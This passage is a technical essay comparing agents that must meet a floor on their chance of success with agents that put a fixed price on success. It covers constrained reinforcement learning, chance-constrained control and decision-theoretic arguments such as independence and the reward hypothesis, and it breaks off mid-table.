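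At a price of 100, a 0.1 chance of success is worth 10. The attempt costs 10.1, so the priced agent is right to stop. A floor agent can't always stop there, because it may need that 0.1 to meet its floor.

They also give an example in which two actions can tie. From the starting state, the risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and the safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. With a failure penalty of D = 4, the risky action costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as the safe one. A planner may then choose either, so its chance of success may be 0.5 or 1. When D is above 4, the safe action has the lower average cost. They prove that every finite problem has a threshold for D above which the agent maximizes its chance of success.

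They also claim that above the threshold the finite penalty selects exactly the same policies as an infinite one. This doesn't hold in general, because their rule for an infinite penalty counts only the cost of successful runs, whereas a priced agent also counts the cost of failed runs. Suppose an agent has to win a coin toss and pay a fee, which is $6 before the toss or $10 after winning it. Its chance of success is ½ either way. In each successful run, paying beforehand costs $6 and paying afterwards costs $10, so the infinite-penalty rule selects paying beforehand. Averaged over all runs, paying beforehand still costs $6 but paying afterwards costs only $5, so the priced agent pays afterwards, whatever its price.

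In their experiments, they used a guessed penalty of 500 on 21 planning-competition problems from two domains, Exploding Blocks World and Drive. In every case the resulting policy was also optimal under the infinite penalty, and the finite version took at most a tenth of the time to solve. They know of no principled way to choose D in advance, but found it easy to guess a large enough value by looking at the problem. Guessing works for a planner who wants the highest possible chance of success. It helps less with an intermediate floor, because the planner will incur unnecessary cost if the price is too high and miss the floor if it is too low.

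### A price that rises after failures

An agent can also learn the price as it goes. It acts for a while as a priced agent, compares its success rate with the floor, and adjusts:

new price = old price + η × (floor − observed success rate),

with the price set to zero if this comes out negative. The step size η controls how strongly the price reacts. A shortfall raises the price and a surplus lowers it, which is how OmniRouter adjusts its price on answer quality. The agent needn't know the transition probabilities to do this, which is a large part of the appeal, since the correct price depends on them.

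Suppose the robot makes many deliveries with a floor of 0.75, a step size of 0.4 and a starting price of $2.95, and measures its success rate accurately before each adjustment. At $2.95 it is quick at the first door and careful at the second, and succeeds half the time. The shortfall of 0.25 raises the price to $3.05. The robot is then careful at both doors and always succeeds, and the surplus of 0.25 lowers the price back to $2.95. The price keeps alternating between these two values, and neither policy is the one the floor agent would choose. But the robot spends half its time on each, so on average it succeeds with probability 0.75 at a cost of $1.25. With a floor of 0.90, each period of risky deliveries would raise the price by 16 cents and each careful one would lower it by 4, so the robot would be careful in four periods out of five, which matches the odds of the lottery without anyone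 having to calculate them.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this works in general for long-run averages. If some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin, the rewards are bounded and the agent's measurements are right on average, then the long-run averages meet the thresholds with probability one. The objective falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. They also warn that one can't stop the process and keep the current policy, because it may be far from optimal.

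Their main example is a monitoring problem. An agent moves between a base R₀ and two sites, R₁ and R₂. From the base it must go to a site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two moves, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

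Suppose each step at a site earns the agent that site's price, and each step at the base earns 1. If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site's price is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both prices equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal and the prices don't single out the correct one.

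They ran the price rule on this problem for 1,000 periods of ten steps each. The policy at R₁ kept switching between never staying and always staying. The agent did not spend the required third of its time at R₁ in any single period, but it did on average over all periods.

The fixed rota R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ solves the problem without a coin, since it also gives each place exactly a third of the time. An agent that follows it needs some memory, because at R₁ it has to know whether it has just arrived. The learned price provides similar memory. As long as it stays above zero, the price equals its starting value plus the step size times the accumulated shortfall, so it records how far behind the agent is at each site. Because the price can't go below zero, exceeding a threshold can offset only a limited amount of later shortfall.

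Calvo-Fullana and colleagues turn this into a remedy by making the price part of the state. During training, the agent practises at randomly chosen states and prices, without the price rule, and learns one policy that takes both the state and the price as inputs. In deployment, the price starts at zero, the rule updates it after each period, and the policy responds to its current value. The agent still switches between priced policies, but it can switch at once because it has already learned all of them. Agents that adjust policy and price together have to relearn the policy each time. In the monitoring problem, one such agent's price for R₁ passed 1 at about period 382,000, but its policy changed only at about period 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between.

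In a larger test, they put an agent in a 10-by-10-unit square with four regions to monitor for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. They trained it for a million iterations and then ran it 100 times, for 200,000 steps each. All 100 runs met all four requirements, and the average time in each region was well above the minimum. The test shows that the method can meet several thresholds at once, but it provides little evidence about cost, because the agent had no other objective to sacrifice and the four requirements together took up only half of its time.

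Alternatively, an agent can do without the price at run time by storing all the policies from training and picking one at random, which gives the same long-run averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical when each policy is a large neural network, because there is no easy way to average the networks themselves.

### Shortfalls that cancel out

Under a guarantee about averages, an agent can make up for a bad period with a good one. Müller and colleagues object to this when the agent has to be safe while it is still learning. If a self-driving car hits a wall on one trip, driving overcautiously on the next doesn't help. They measure the problem with regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short over all its attempts. Weak regret subtracts surpluses from shortfalls, while strong regret adds up only the shortfalls. Over 1,000 periods of deliveries, the robot with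 a price that flips between $2.95 and $3.05 has a weak regret of zero. But it falls short by 0.25 in 500 of those periods, so its strong regret is 125, and this keeps growing for as long as the robot works.

The swings come from the method and not from a loose analysis, and a smaller step size doesn't remove them. Szepesvári shows this with a very simple problem in which an agent chooses an expensive action with probability x, incurs an average cost of x, and must keep x at ½ or more. At prices below 1 the best x is 0, and at prices above 1 it is 1. In his simulation, an agent that adjusts its policy quickly and its price slowly keeps swinging between these extremes. If the price adjusts quickly and the policy slowly, x settles at ½, because the policy responds to the average of many price changes.

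Szepesvári is surprised that nearly all the papers that use two speeds chose the version that swings. Paternain and colleagues describe such a method, which updates the policy faster, and in 2019 they stated that it converges to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers used the monitoring problem to show that methods of this type don't in general converge to an optimal policy. Both statements can be true if the first is about the value of the solution and the second about the policy that attains it. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that his own version works, and he lists finding one as an open problem.

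Another remedy is to break the ties. Müller and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small term that holds the price down, each with weight τ. The modified problem has a single solution, and both the policy and the price move steadily towards it. In Szepesvári's example, the bonus makes x = ½ the only best choice at a price of 1, since that is the most random option. The term on the price lowers x slightly, to about ½ − τ. With τ = 0.01, the agent chooses the expensive action about 49 per cent of the time, a little short of its floor. A smaller τ reduces this shortfall but slows convergence, so they choose τ according to how many attempts the agent will make.

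They prove that, with this change, the strong regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt goes to zero. They describe it as the first method of its type with such a guarantee. The guarantee covers problems with a finite number of states and actions and a fixed number of steps. In tests on simple environments, the modified algorithm kept its strong regret under control, unlike the unmodified ones.

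### Constraints on bad outcomes

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. A plan that costs $5 in every run has the same expected cost as one that costs $100 in one run out of twenty and nothing in the rest. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the averages in the objective and the constraints with measures of risk. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, say the worst tenth. By this measure the first plan costs $5 and the second costs $50, because half of the worst tenth of its runs cost $100 and the other half cost nothing.

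Risk measures of this kind are not linear in the occupancy measure, so the zero-gap theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But conditional value at risk equals the minimum, over a cutoff t, of t plus a second term. That term is the average amount by which the loss exceeds t, counted as zero when it doesn't, divided by the fraction of cases that count as worst. For a fixed t this is an ordinary average, so Lee and colleagues keep t as an extra variable and put prices on the constraints for each fixed t. They show that this leaves no gap if Slater's condition holds for all values of t in some range around the best one. They then run a standard learning algorithm inside a loop that adjusts the cutoffs and the prices.

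Their measure applies to the rewards at single steps, not to the total over a run. This makes sense for damage, which can happen at any step, but it suits a success floor poorly. A successful run earns its reward at just one step, so the worst tenth of steps would normally earn nothing. Their framework allows a mix of ordinary averages and risk measures, so a designer could still use it by averaging success and applying the risk measure to cost.

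### Continuous motion

Ties are less of an obstacle when states and actions are continuous. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in this setting, such as a robot whose movements in the plane are slightly noisy. If no single state has a positive probability of occurring, deterministic policies can achieve everything that randomized ones can, and the duality gap is zero even if only deterministic policies are allowed. The noise supplies the randomness that would otherwise come from a coin flip. For example, if a robot is equally likely to arrive at the first door slightly to the left or slightly to the right, a fixed rule that makes it careful on the left and quick on the right gives the required odds of ½.

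Knowing the price still doesn't determine the rule. At $3, "careful on the left", "careful on the right", "always quick" and "always careful" all tie. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can be hard to find even for someone who knows the best price. They break the ties with a small penalty on large actions and another on the price. Their theorem, like that of Paternain and colleagues, is for discounted rewards.

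In some problems each price has only one best policy, and then the simple recipe works. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider a moving vehicle pushed around by random disturbances. It fails if it leaves a safe region before a deadline T. The planner minimizes expected cost while keeping the probability of failure at most Δ, so the success floor is 1 − Δ. The control cost rises with the square of the force, and cost stops accumulating when the vehicle fails.

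Patil and colleagues define the exit time as the moment when the vehicle leaves the safe region, or T if it never does. The probability of failure is then the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the vehicle is on the region's boundary at the exit time and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this quantity by the price gives a final charge for ending on the boundary, so standard optimal control methods apply. Many earlier methods replaced the probability with a cautious upper bound, which can raise the cost unnecessarily or make a feasible task appear infeasible. Patil and colleagues avoid this by pricing the exact probability.

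Their proof that the gap is zero rests on three assumptions:

- The noise has to act through the same channels as the controls, and control has to be cheaper in the directions where there is more noise. This gives a unique best policy at every price.
- Some policy has to keep the probability of failure strictly below Δ, which is Slater's condition again.
- The probability of failure has to vary continuously with the price.

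The requirement on the channels is restrictive. For example, a vehicle whose motors can't push against a random crosswind doesn't meet it. Continuity hasn't been proved. Patil and colleagues expect it to hold under mild conditions and leave the analysis for later. Without continuity, a change in price could make the chance of success jump past the floor, as the sender's jumps from 0.50 to 0.99.

When all three hold, the planner can raise the price while the vehicle fails too often, lower it while the vehicle is safer than necessary, and stop once the probability of failure is close enough to Δ. The policy at that price is also the floor agent's policy, so the price needs no further updates. To estimate the probability of failure at a given price, the planner simulates many runs of the vehicle with its controls switched off and gives more weight to the runs that the best policy would make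 more likely. It therefore doesn't have to compute the policy until the end. The method was tested in simulation on a two-dimensional mobile robot and a car model with a five-dimensional state.

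## Is the floor agent an ordinary maximizer? One price per task or one price for all

Someone watching the vehicle that Patil and colleagues study could not tell whether it had been given a success floor or the matching price. From this, one could easily conclude that a floor agent is an ordinary maximizer whose designer wrote the utility function in an unusual way.

### The disguise argument

That view rests on two premises.

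1. For each task with a convex cost frontier, and each floor below the highest attainable chance of success, there is a price λ at which the floor agent's plan maximizes λ·S − C.
2. An agent whose plan maximizes λ·S − C does what an expected-utility maximizer would do if it valued success at λ and subtracted the cost.

The conclusion that the floor agent is really an expected-utility maximizer doesn't follow, even if every frontier is convex and no ties arise. Without those assumptions, one can also dispute the first premise, since some menus contain unsupported plans and some prices leave the agent indifferent between good and bad plans.

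Both premises concern one task at a time. They establish that each task has a price that works for it, but not that any single price works for every task. The conclusion needs a single price because an expected-utility maximizer has one utility function for every situation it meets.

Likewise, the figure X that an observer infers from the choices of Yudkowsky's hospital administrator depends on that year's budget and patients. With twice the budget, she would fund more expensive treatments, and an observer who had taken X as her valuation of a life would predict her choices wrongly.

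### The same floor on harder tasks

In the exponential example, where the success probability is 1 − e^(−kx), the two agents' choices can diverge as k falls and the task gets harder. One agent has a success floor of 0.95. The other has a fixed price of $20, which leads it to the same success probability when k = 1.

| k | Floor agent: spending | Floor agent: implied price | Priced agent: spending | Priced agent: chance of success |
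|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 | $20 | $3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | $6.0 | $40 | $4.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | $30 | $200 | $6.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | $60 | $400 | $0 | 0 |

The floor agent has to spend ln(20)/k, where the slope of its frontier is 20/k. The priced agent spends ln(20k)/k and succeeds with probability 1 − 1/(20k).

The two agents are indistinguishable on the first task. As the task gets harder, the priced agent's spending rises to about $7.36 when k is near 0.14, then falls. At k = 0.05, even the first dollar adds only about 0.05 to the chance of success, which is worth about a dollar, so the agent doesn't start. The floor agent always succeeds 95 times in 100, and its spending grows without limit as k approaches zero. An observer who inferred a price of $20 from its behavior on the first task would predict that it spends nothing at k = 0.05, but it spends $60.

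A defender of the disguise argument could reply that the floor should apply to the agent's whole workload. Suppose half of its tasks have k = 1 and half have k = 0.05, and it must succeed 95% of the time on average. A single price of $210 then works for both kinds of task. The agent spends $5.35 on each easy task, succeeding with probability 0.995, and $47.03 on each hard one, succeeding with probability 0.905. It spends $26.19 per task on average, compared with $31.46 if the floor applies to each task separately. But this price depends on the mix of tasks. If the hard tasks have k = 0.1 instead, it falls to $110.

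### A utility function that almost works

The table rules out a fixed price per success with every dollar counting equally, but another fixed utility function can reproduce the floor agent's column exactly.

Suppose a success after spending x is worth x^(−0.158) and a failure is worth nothing. The expected utility of spending x is then (1 − e^(−kx))·x^(−0.158). Writing t for kx turns this into k^0.158·(1 − e^(−t))·t^(−0.158). The factor k^0.158 doesn't depend on t, so the best t is about 3.0 for every task, which gives a success probability of 0.95. An expected-utility maximizer with this unusual utility function would spend $3, $6, $30 and $60 on the four tasks, just as the floor agent does.

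The match depends on the exponential form. Suppose the agent must choose between a plan that succeeds with probability 0.95 at a cost of $3 and one that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of $1. An agent with a floor of 0.95 takes the first. The utility function gives the first plan 0.95 × 3^(−0.158), or about 0.80, and the second 0.90, so an agent maximizing it takes the second. One could keep looking for functions that fit each new choice, but settling the matter requires a test that every expected-utility maximizer passes, whatever its utility function.

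### The independence test

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles comes from maximizing expected utility if and only if it meets four conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of gambles (completeness), contain no cycles (transitivity), and satisfy independence and continuity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem.

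Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change your preference between them. In Bowling and colleagues' example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, as long as both coins have the same chance of heads. An expected-utility maximizer always satisfies this, because mixing multiplies both expected utilities by the same fraction and adds the same amount to each.

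Suppose the floor is 0.92, the agent has the same two plans, and a fair coin decides whether the task gets done for free. If it does, the agent needs neither plan.

| Situation | Plan A | Plan B | Floor agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | 0.95 for $3 | 0.90 for $1 | A |
| Half-and-half with free, certain success | 0.975 for $1.50 | 0.95 for $0.50 | B |

In the first row, only plan A meets the floor. In the second row, both plans do, and B is cheaper. The agent's ranking of the two plans reverses, so no utility function over success and cost can produce both rankings.

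The reversal also shows up in the prices implied by the agent's choices. In the first row, the agent takes A, paying $2 for an extra 0.05 of success. A priced agent would do that only if λ is at least $40. In the second row, it takes B, refusing to pay $1 for an extra 0.025, which a priced agent would do only if λ is at most $40. A priced agent could make both choices only at exactly $40, where it is indifferent between the plans. But if plan A cost $4, the floor agent would still take A in the first row and B in the second, and those choices would require a price of exactly $60. No single price therefore explains the floor agent's choices at both costs of A.

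One can argue from independence that the reversal is a mistake. The coin's lucky half is identical under both plans, so the agent's choice matters only in the other half, where it is the same choice as before. The floor agent's designer can answer that the instruction was about the overall chance of success, and the lucky half supplies some of that, so the agent needs less reliability from its own plan. I find nothing in the arithmetic that settles this, but the disguise argument fails either way, because it depends on the floor agent already being a maximizer, and the reversal shows that it isn't one.

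Continuity fails too. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose the floor is 0.92. Plans A and B both succeed with probability 0.92 and cost $1 and $3, while plan C is free and succeeds with probability 0.50. Mixing even a one-in-a-million chance of C into A puts the mixture below the floor, so it ranks below B. A alone ranks above B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

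### Fixed error rates in statistics

Statisticians have had much the same dispute about hypothesis tests, which can go wrong in two ways. In an example from Birnbaum (1977), *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, a lamp manufacturer has to decide whether to sell a batch. He considers a batch good if 4% of the lamps are defective and bad if 10% are, and he sells it only if a sample of 25 lamps contains fewer than 3 defective ones. He therefore holds back a good batch about 8% of the time and sells a bad one about 54% of the time. These error probabilities are called α and β, and making the rule stricter lowers β but raises α.

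The theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson identifies the best available tests, those with the lowest β for their α, but gives no rule for choosing among them. Many researchers fix α at 0.05 and take the test with the lowest β. This is a floor agent's rule with β in place of cost, since the researcher caps one error rate and minimizes the other.

D. V. Lindley and L. J. Savage argued that a coherent researcher would choose differently. In Birnbaum's formal version, every test is a point in a square with α on one axis and β on the other.

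1. Suppose the researcher considers two different tests, P and P′, equally good.
2. Assume that mixing each of them with the same third test R, at the same odds, gives two tests that are again equally good. This is the independence condition applied to tests.
3. The two mixtures lie the same fraction of the way from R to P and from R to P′. By similar triangles, the line between them is parallel to the line from P to P′.
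4. Moving R around the edge of the square and varying the odds fills the square with parallel lines, each made up of equally good tests.

The researcher therefore trades α against β at one rate everywhere. A Bayesian who minimizes expected loss does the same, at a rate that depends on the prior probability of each hypothesis and how bad each error is. Savage concluded that anyone who accepts the argument is a Bayesian, whether or not they wanted to be.

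A fixed α breaks this pattern. Suppose we test whether a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1 has a mean of 0 or 1. At the best test with α = 0.05, the slope of the trade-off between the two errors gives the implied weight of a false rejection relative to a miss.

| Observations | β when α = 0.05 | Implied weight of a false rejection, relative to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 3.1 |
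| 9 | 0.088 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

With one observation, the researcher behaves as if a false rejection were three times as bad as a miss, and with 25, as if a miss were about 70 times as bad as a false rejection. A Bayesian could match the researcher's behavior in any one row but not in all of them.

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, asks whether this should persuade a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian. He discusses a theorem by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) showing that a researcher who always tests at 0.05, whatever the sample size, is committed to accepting a set of trades that together guarantee a loss. The trades involve multiplying the risks of tests by arbitrary numbers, and Malinsky can find no laboratory procedure that corresponds to those numbers. If they are read as the odds of a coin that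 decides which test to run, the argument depends on a principle about mixed tests that statisticians dispute, and they have known since at least a 1958 paper by D. R. Cox that a fixed α does badly for such tests.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the researcher gets 9 or 25 observations. Testing at the 0.05 level in both cases gives an average β of 0.044. Testing at about 0.092 with the small sample and 0.008 with the large one keeps the same average α and lowers the average β to 0.026. Malinsky argues that people have a compelling reason to change their methods only when their own commitments defeat each other. He grants that researchers who use a fixed level have such a reason if they want low risk averaged over the tests in an experiment. Likewise, a firm that cares about its total failures and total costs has a reason to replace the agent's floor on each task with one price, which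 saved about $5 a task in the workload above, but a client who needs a 0.95 chance of success on her own document does not.

Birnbaum objected to the mixing step. In some research, he would prefer a test with error rates of (0.05, 0.05) to one with (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and be indifferent between the last two. A coin toss between those two also has error rates of (0.05, 0.05), so his preferences violate the condition. His reason is that the (0.05, 0.05) test always yields strong evidence, while the others may yield only weak evidence. But he limits the objection to tests that researchers read as evidence. When the result is an act, such as selling lamps, he treats the mixing step as plausible. Floor agents act, so his objection does little to defend them.

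Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, had the impression that Savage was doing missionary work, telling the followers of Neyman and Pearson that they already agreed with him at heart. Smith thought the argument irrelevant, because their theory never required a researcher's conviction to depend on α and β alone. The disguise argument makes a similar claim, that the floor agent is already a maximizer, but the Lindley–Savage argument is better constructed because it includes the mixing condition as a premise. A researcher who keeps α at 0.05 for every sample size rejects that premise in practice, so the argument shows that she would have to change to be a Bayesian.

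### Equivalent on paper

Operations researchers argued over chance constraints for similar reasons. Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), compared chance-constrained models with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner pays to repair a shortfall after it happens. Using Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they argued that much of the practical usefulness disappears when moving from one model to the other. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient" as a modelling technique.

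In the exponential example, two agents can choose the same plan and still value a change in the task differently. At k = 0.05, an agent with a floor of 0.95 and an agent with a price of $400 both spend $60 and succeed equally often, so the two problems have the same solution. If each is then offered a tool that raises k to 0.1, the floor agent will pay up to $30, the amount the tool saves it. The priced agent will pay up to $33, because it would also use the tool to raise its chance of success to 0.975, which it values.

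In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983), Charnes and Cooper replied that their critics had contrived a very simple example to indict the whole field, and had analysed it incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this issue was tangential and left their conclusions intact. An error in one example would weaken the case against chance constraints as a practical tool, though that case also rested on a survey of how people had applied them. But a floor would still violate independence, which can be shown in two lines of arithmetic.

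Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, had already drawn that conclusion for investors. His investor maximizes expected wealth while keeping the probability of ruin (wealth below some survival level) at or under a cap. With a fixed cap, no increase in expected wealth can compensate for a small increase in the risk of ruin. Arzac points out that this contradicts continuity and independence, so no utility function can represent the investor's ranking.

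He then considered an investor who cares only about these two quantities and does accept the axioms. A result of Harry Markowitz implies that such an investor must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times the probability of ruin. On a plot of the two quantities, equally good portfolios then lie on parallel straight lines, as equally good tests did for Lindley and Savage.

In Arzac's two-asset example, putting half of the money in the first asset gives an expected wealth of 0.89 and a 0.35 probability of ruin. Putting in two-thirds gives 0.97 and 0.55, and putting in everything gives 1.12 and 0.75. If the probability of ruin is capped at 0.6, the investor chooses two-thirds. But an even lottery between the other two portfolios would have the same 0.55 probability of ruin and an expected wealth of about 1.005, so two-thirds is an unsupported plan, one that no penalty on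 ruin makes the best choice. Arzac notes that he is using Everett's method in reverse, since Everett wanted to reach the plans in the gaps and Arzac wants to exclude them. He advises computing the best portfolio for every cap, discarding the unsupported ones and then choosing from the rest, so that the trade-off determines the cap.

### Replacing the floor with a target

Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, imagine an engineer choosing between two designs under a reliability requirement. One design just meets the required probability of satisfying every safety constraint. The other costs a penny more and always satisfies them. An engineer who minimizes cost subject to the requirement will always choose the cheaper design, possibly without noticing that the other existed.

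If the requirement is 0.95, the extra penny raises the probability of success by 0.05, so a priced agent would pay it whenever the price of success is above 20 cents. The same floor implied a price of $20 in the exponential example. Bordley and Pollock worry about product liability law, under which a company can be liable for an injury that a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented. They also list an anomaly in which better information leaves the planner with a worse expected result.

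In their beam example, an engineer wants the lightest beam that stays within a permitted deflection with probability α. The best width doesn't depend on the material's density, because density scales the mass of every candidate equally. In an aircraft wing, however, each extra millimetre of width requires more fuel if the material is denser. A priced agent responds to this change in the price of effort, but a floor agent ignores it.

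Many engineers find utility functions hard to specify, so Bordley and Pollock translate them into probabilities. The agent doesn't know exactly how low its cost must be, so it treats the cost target T as random. It maximizes the probability that it both satisfies the constraints and keeps its cost within T. The agent still has a utility function, because the utility of a cost is the probability that the cost is within T.

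In the exponential example, let T follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $19. The agent maximizes (1 − e^(−kx))·e^(−x/19). At k = 1 it spends $3.0 and succeeds with probability 0.95, like the floor agent. It spends $4.7 and succeeds with probability 0.90 at k = 0.5, $10.6 with probability 0.66 at k = 0.1, and $13.4 with probability 0.49 at k = 0.05. As k falls, its success probability drops more slowly than that of the agent with a price of $20, but it doesn't maintain a floor either.

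Taking the logarithm of that objective and multiplying by 19 gives 19·log S − C, which has the price on log p that Prékopa's theorem gave for the capacity supplier. Unlike its logarithm, S·e^(−C/19) is an average over outcomes, as long as the agent fixes its spending in advance. So an agent with a price on log p can be an expected-utility maximizer, with a utility function that isn't linear in cost. Bordley and Pollock note that if cost and safety are independent, their problem is the Lagrangian of the chance-constrained problem in logarithms, with the multiplier set to 1.

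### Three meanings of "maximizer"

Whether a floor agent is a maximizer depends on how much one asks of the word.

In the weakest sense, an agent is a maximizer if some function is highest at whatever the agent does. A floor agent meets this definition, since one can assign −C to every plan that meets the floor and minus infinity to every other plan. But everything else meets it too. A stone rolling downhill maximizes a function that is 1 for its actual path and 0 for all others. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the same point about learning agents. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives the agent 1 only when it does what the policy prescribes. They call the question "rather trivial" on this definition. A function fitted this way carries no information about what the agent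 would do on the next task.

In decision theory, a maximizer has one fixed utility function over outcomes. The independence test shows that a floor agent has no such function, except in special cases, such as when the floor is too low ever to matter or when one function happens to fit a narrow family of tasks.

One can escape the test by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "caught the train with a plan that met the floor" and "caught the train with a plan that didn't" count as different outcomes. The utility function can then penalize the second, and the reversal disappears. But two travellers who caught the same train and spent the same amount now have different outcomes because of what might have happened to them. A utility function over such outcomes is in effect a function over plans, and any ranking of plans then counts as maximizing utility.

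Suppose the floor is exactly 1. The agent takes the cheapest certain success if there is one and otherwise maximizes the chance of success, using cost only to break ties. This agent satisfies independence, because a mixture's chance of success and expected cost are weighted averages of those of its components. It violates only continuity. Bordley and Pollock cite a review by Fishburn and LaValle, who concluded that continuity is the one axiom a person can defensibly give up. They add that in engineering, insisting on certainty often leaves no feasible design or only unaffordable ones.

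The most demanding sense is the one in Sutton's reward hypothesis, where a maximizer pursues the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward depending only on the latest step can express an agent's preferences in this form exactly when those preferences satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth about delay. In the simplest case of the fifth condition, two possible histories are equally likely, a given extra step is added to the start of one of them, and the agent must not care which one gets it. The general version allows each kind of step to shrink the importance of everything after it by a fixed factor.

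The priced agent meets all five conditions, with a reward of λ for reaching the goal and a charge for each action. So does Bordley and Pollock's agent with the exponential target, if reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each dollar spent reduces the value of later success by about 5%. The agent that values success at x^(−0.158) has a fixed utility function but fails the fifth condition, so it has no fixed reward of this kind. Spending an extra dollar at the start reduces the value of a success by about 10% if it would otherwise have cost $1, but by only about 4% if it would have cost $3. No fixed factor can match both reductions unless the agent also keeps track of its total spending.

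The floor agent fails earlier, because it violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show this with a type of problem Szepesvári had raised against the hypothesis, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected value of a second at zero or above. Gamble A yields 0.5 and 0 on the two rewards, and gamble B yields 1 and −1. A ranks higher because B breaks the constraint. Mixing each equally with an outcome that yields 0 and 1 gives 0.25 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5 and 0 for B. Both now satisfy the constraint, so B ranks higher. (Their example for continuity contains an error, because the outcome they call infeasible satisfies the constraint in their own table. Replacing it with any outcome whose second reward is −1 fixes the example.) On their account, the hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, which a success floor does not.

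Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They define an objective, almost identical to the floor agent's, that ranks policies below a threshold on one reward by that reward and policies at or above it by a second reward. They prove that no single reward produces this ranking unless the two rewards already rank all policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or none exceeds it. Any single reward that did express such a combination would have to be a weighted sum of the two, as in the Lagrangian.

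They require the single reward to match the whole ranking of policies, not only the best one, because learning algorithms in complicated settings rarely find the best one. In the example of the robot with two doors, the best policy under a floor of 0.5 is to be quick at the first door and careful at the second, and this is also the best policy at any price between $2 and $3. But under the floor, "careful at both", which always succeeds and costs $2, ranks above "quick at both", which costs nothing and fails three times in four. At a price of $2.50, "quick at both" ranks higher and is the second-best policy, so training that stops short of the best policy could settle on it.

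## New information and replanning

Most agents learn as they work. When an attempt fails or a test shows that the job is harder than it looked, the agent can replan the rest of the task. An instruction such as "succeed with probability at least 0.90" can then be read in two ways.

A planned floor applies to the success probability of the whole plan, averaged over everything the agent may learn along the way. A re-imposed floor applies to the success probability of the remaining task each time the agent learns something and replans. A priced agent doesn't need this distinction because it keeps the same price λ whatever it learns.

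### A second attempt after a failure

Suppose a first attempt at a task costs $1 and succeeds half the time. If it fails, the agent sees the failure and can spend a further x dollars, which succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x). The whole plan succeeds with probability

S = ½ + ½·(1 − e^(−x)) = 1 − ½·e^(−x)

and costs 1 + ½x on average, because the agent pays x only when the first attempt fails.

Under a planned floor of 0.90, e^(−x) can be at most 0.2, so the agent spends ln 5, or about $1.61, after a failure. A priced agent with a price of $5 spends the same amount, because the remaining task is the exponential example with k = 1, where an agent with a price λ above 1 spends ln λ. An agent with a re-imposed floor considers only the remaining task, so it needs 1 − e^(−x) ≥ 0.90 and spends ln 10, or about $2.30, as a priced agent would at $10.

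| Instruction | Spending after a failure | Chance of success after a failure | Overall chance of success | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned floor of 0.90 | $1.61 | 0.80 | 0.90 | $1.80 |
| Fixed price of $5 | $1.61 | 0.80 | 0.90 | $1.80 |
| Re-imposed floor of 0.90 | $2.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | $2.15 |

The re-imposed floor overshoots because it does not count the runs in which the first attempt succeeded. If the agent has at least a 0.90 chance of success after any news, its overall chance is at least 0.90, and it is higher if some news raises the chance above 0.90. Every plan that meets the re-imposed floor therefore also meets the planned floor. Many plans that meet the planned floor fail the re-imposed one, so the minimum cost under the re-imposed floor can be higher but never lower.

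The difference grows if the agent also learns how hard the rest of the task is. Suppose that after a failure, spending x succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kx), and that the agent learns from the failure whether k is 1 or 0.5, which are equally likely.

| k revealed by the failure | Planned floor: spending | Planned floor: chance | Planned floor: price | Re-imposed floor: spending | Re-imposed floor: chance | Re-imposed floor: price |
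|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
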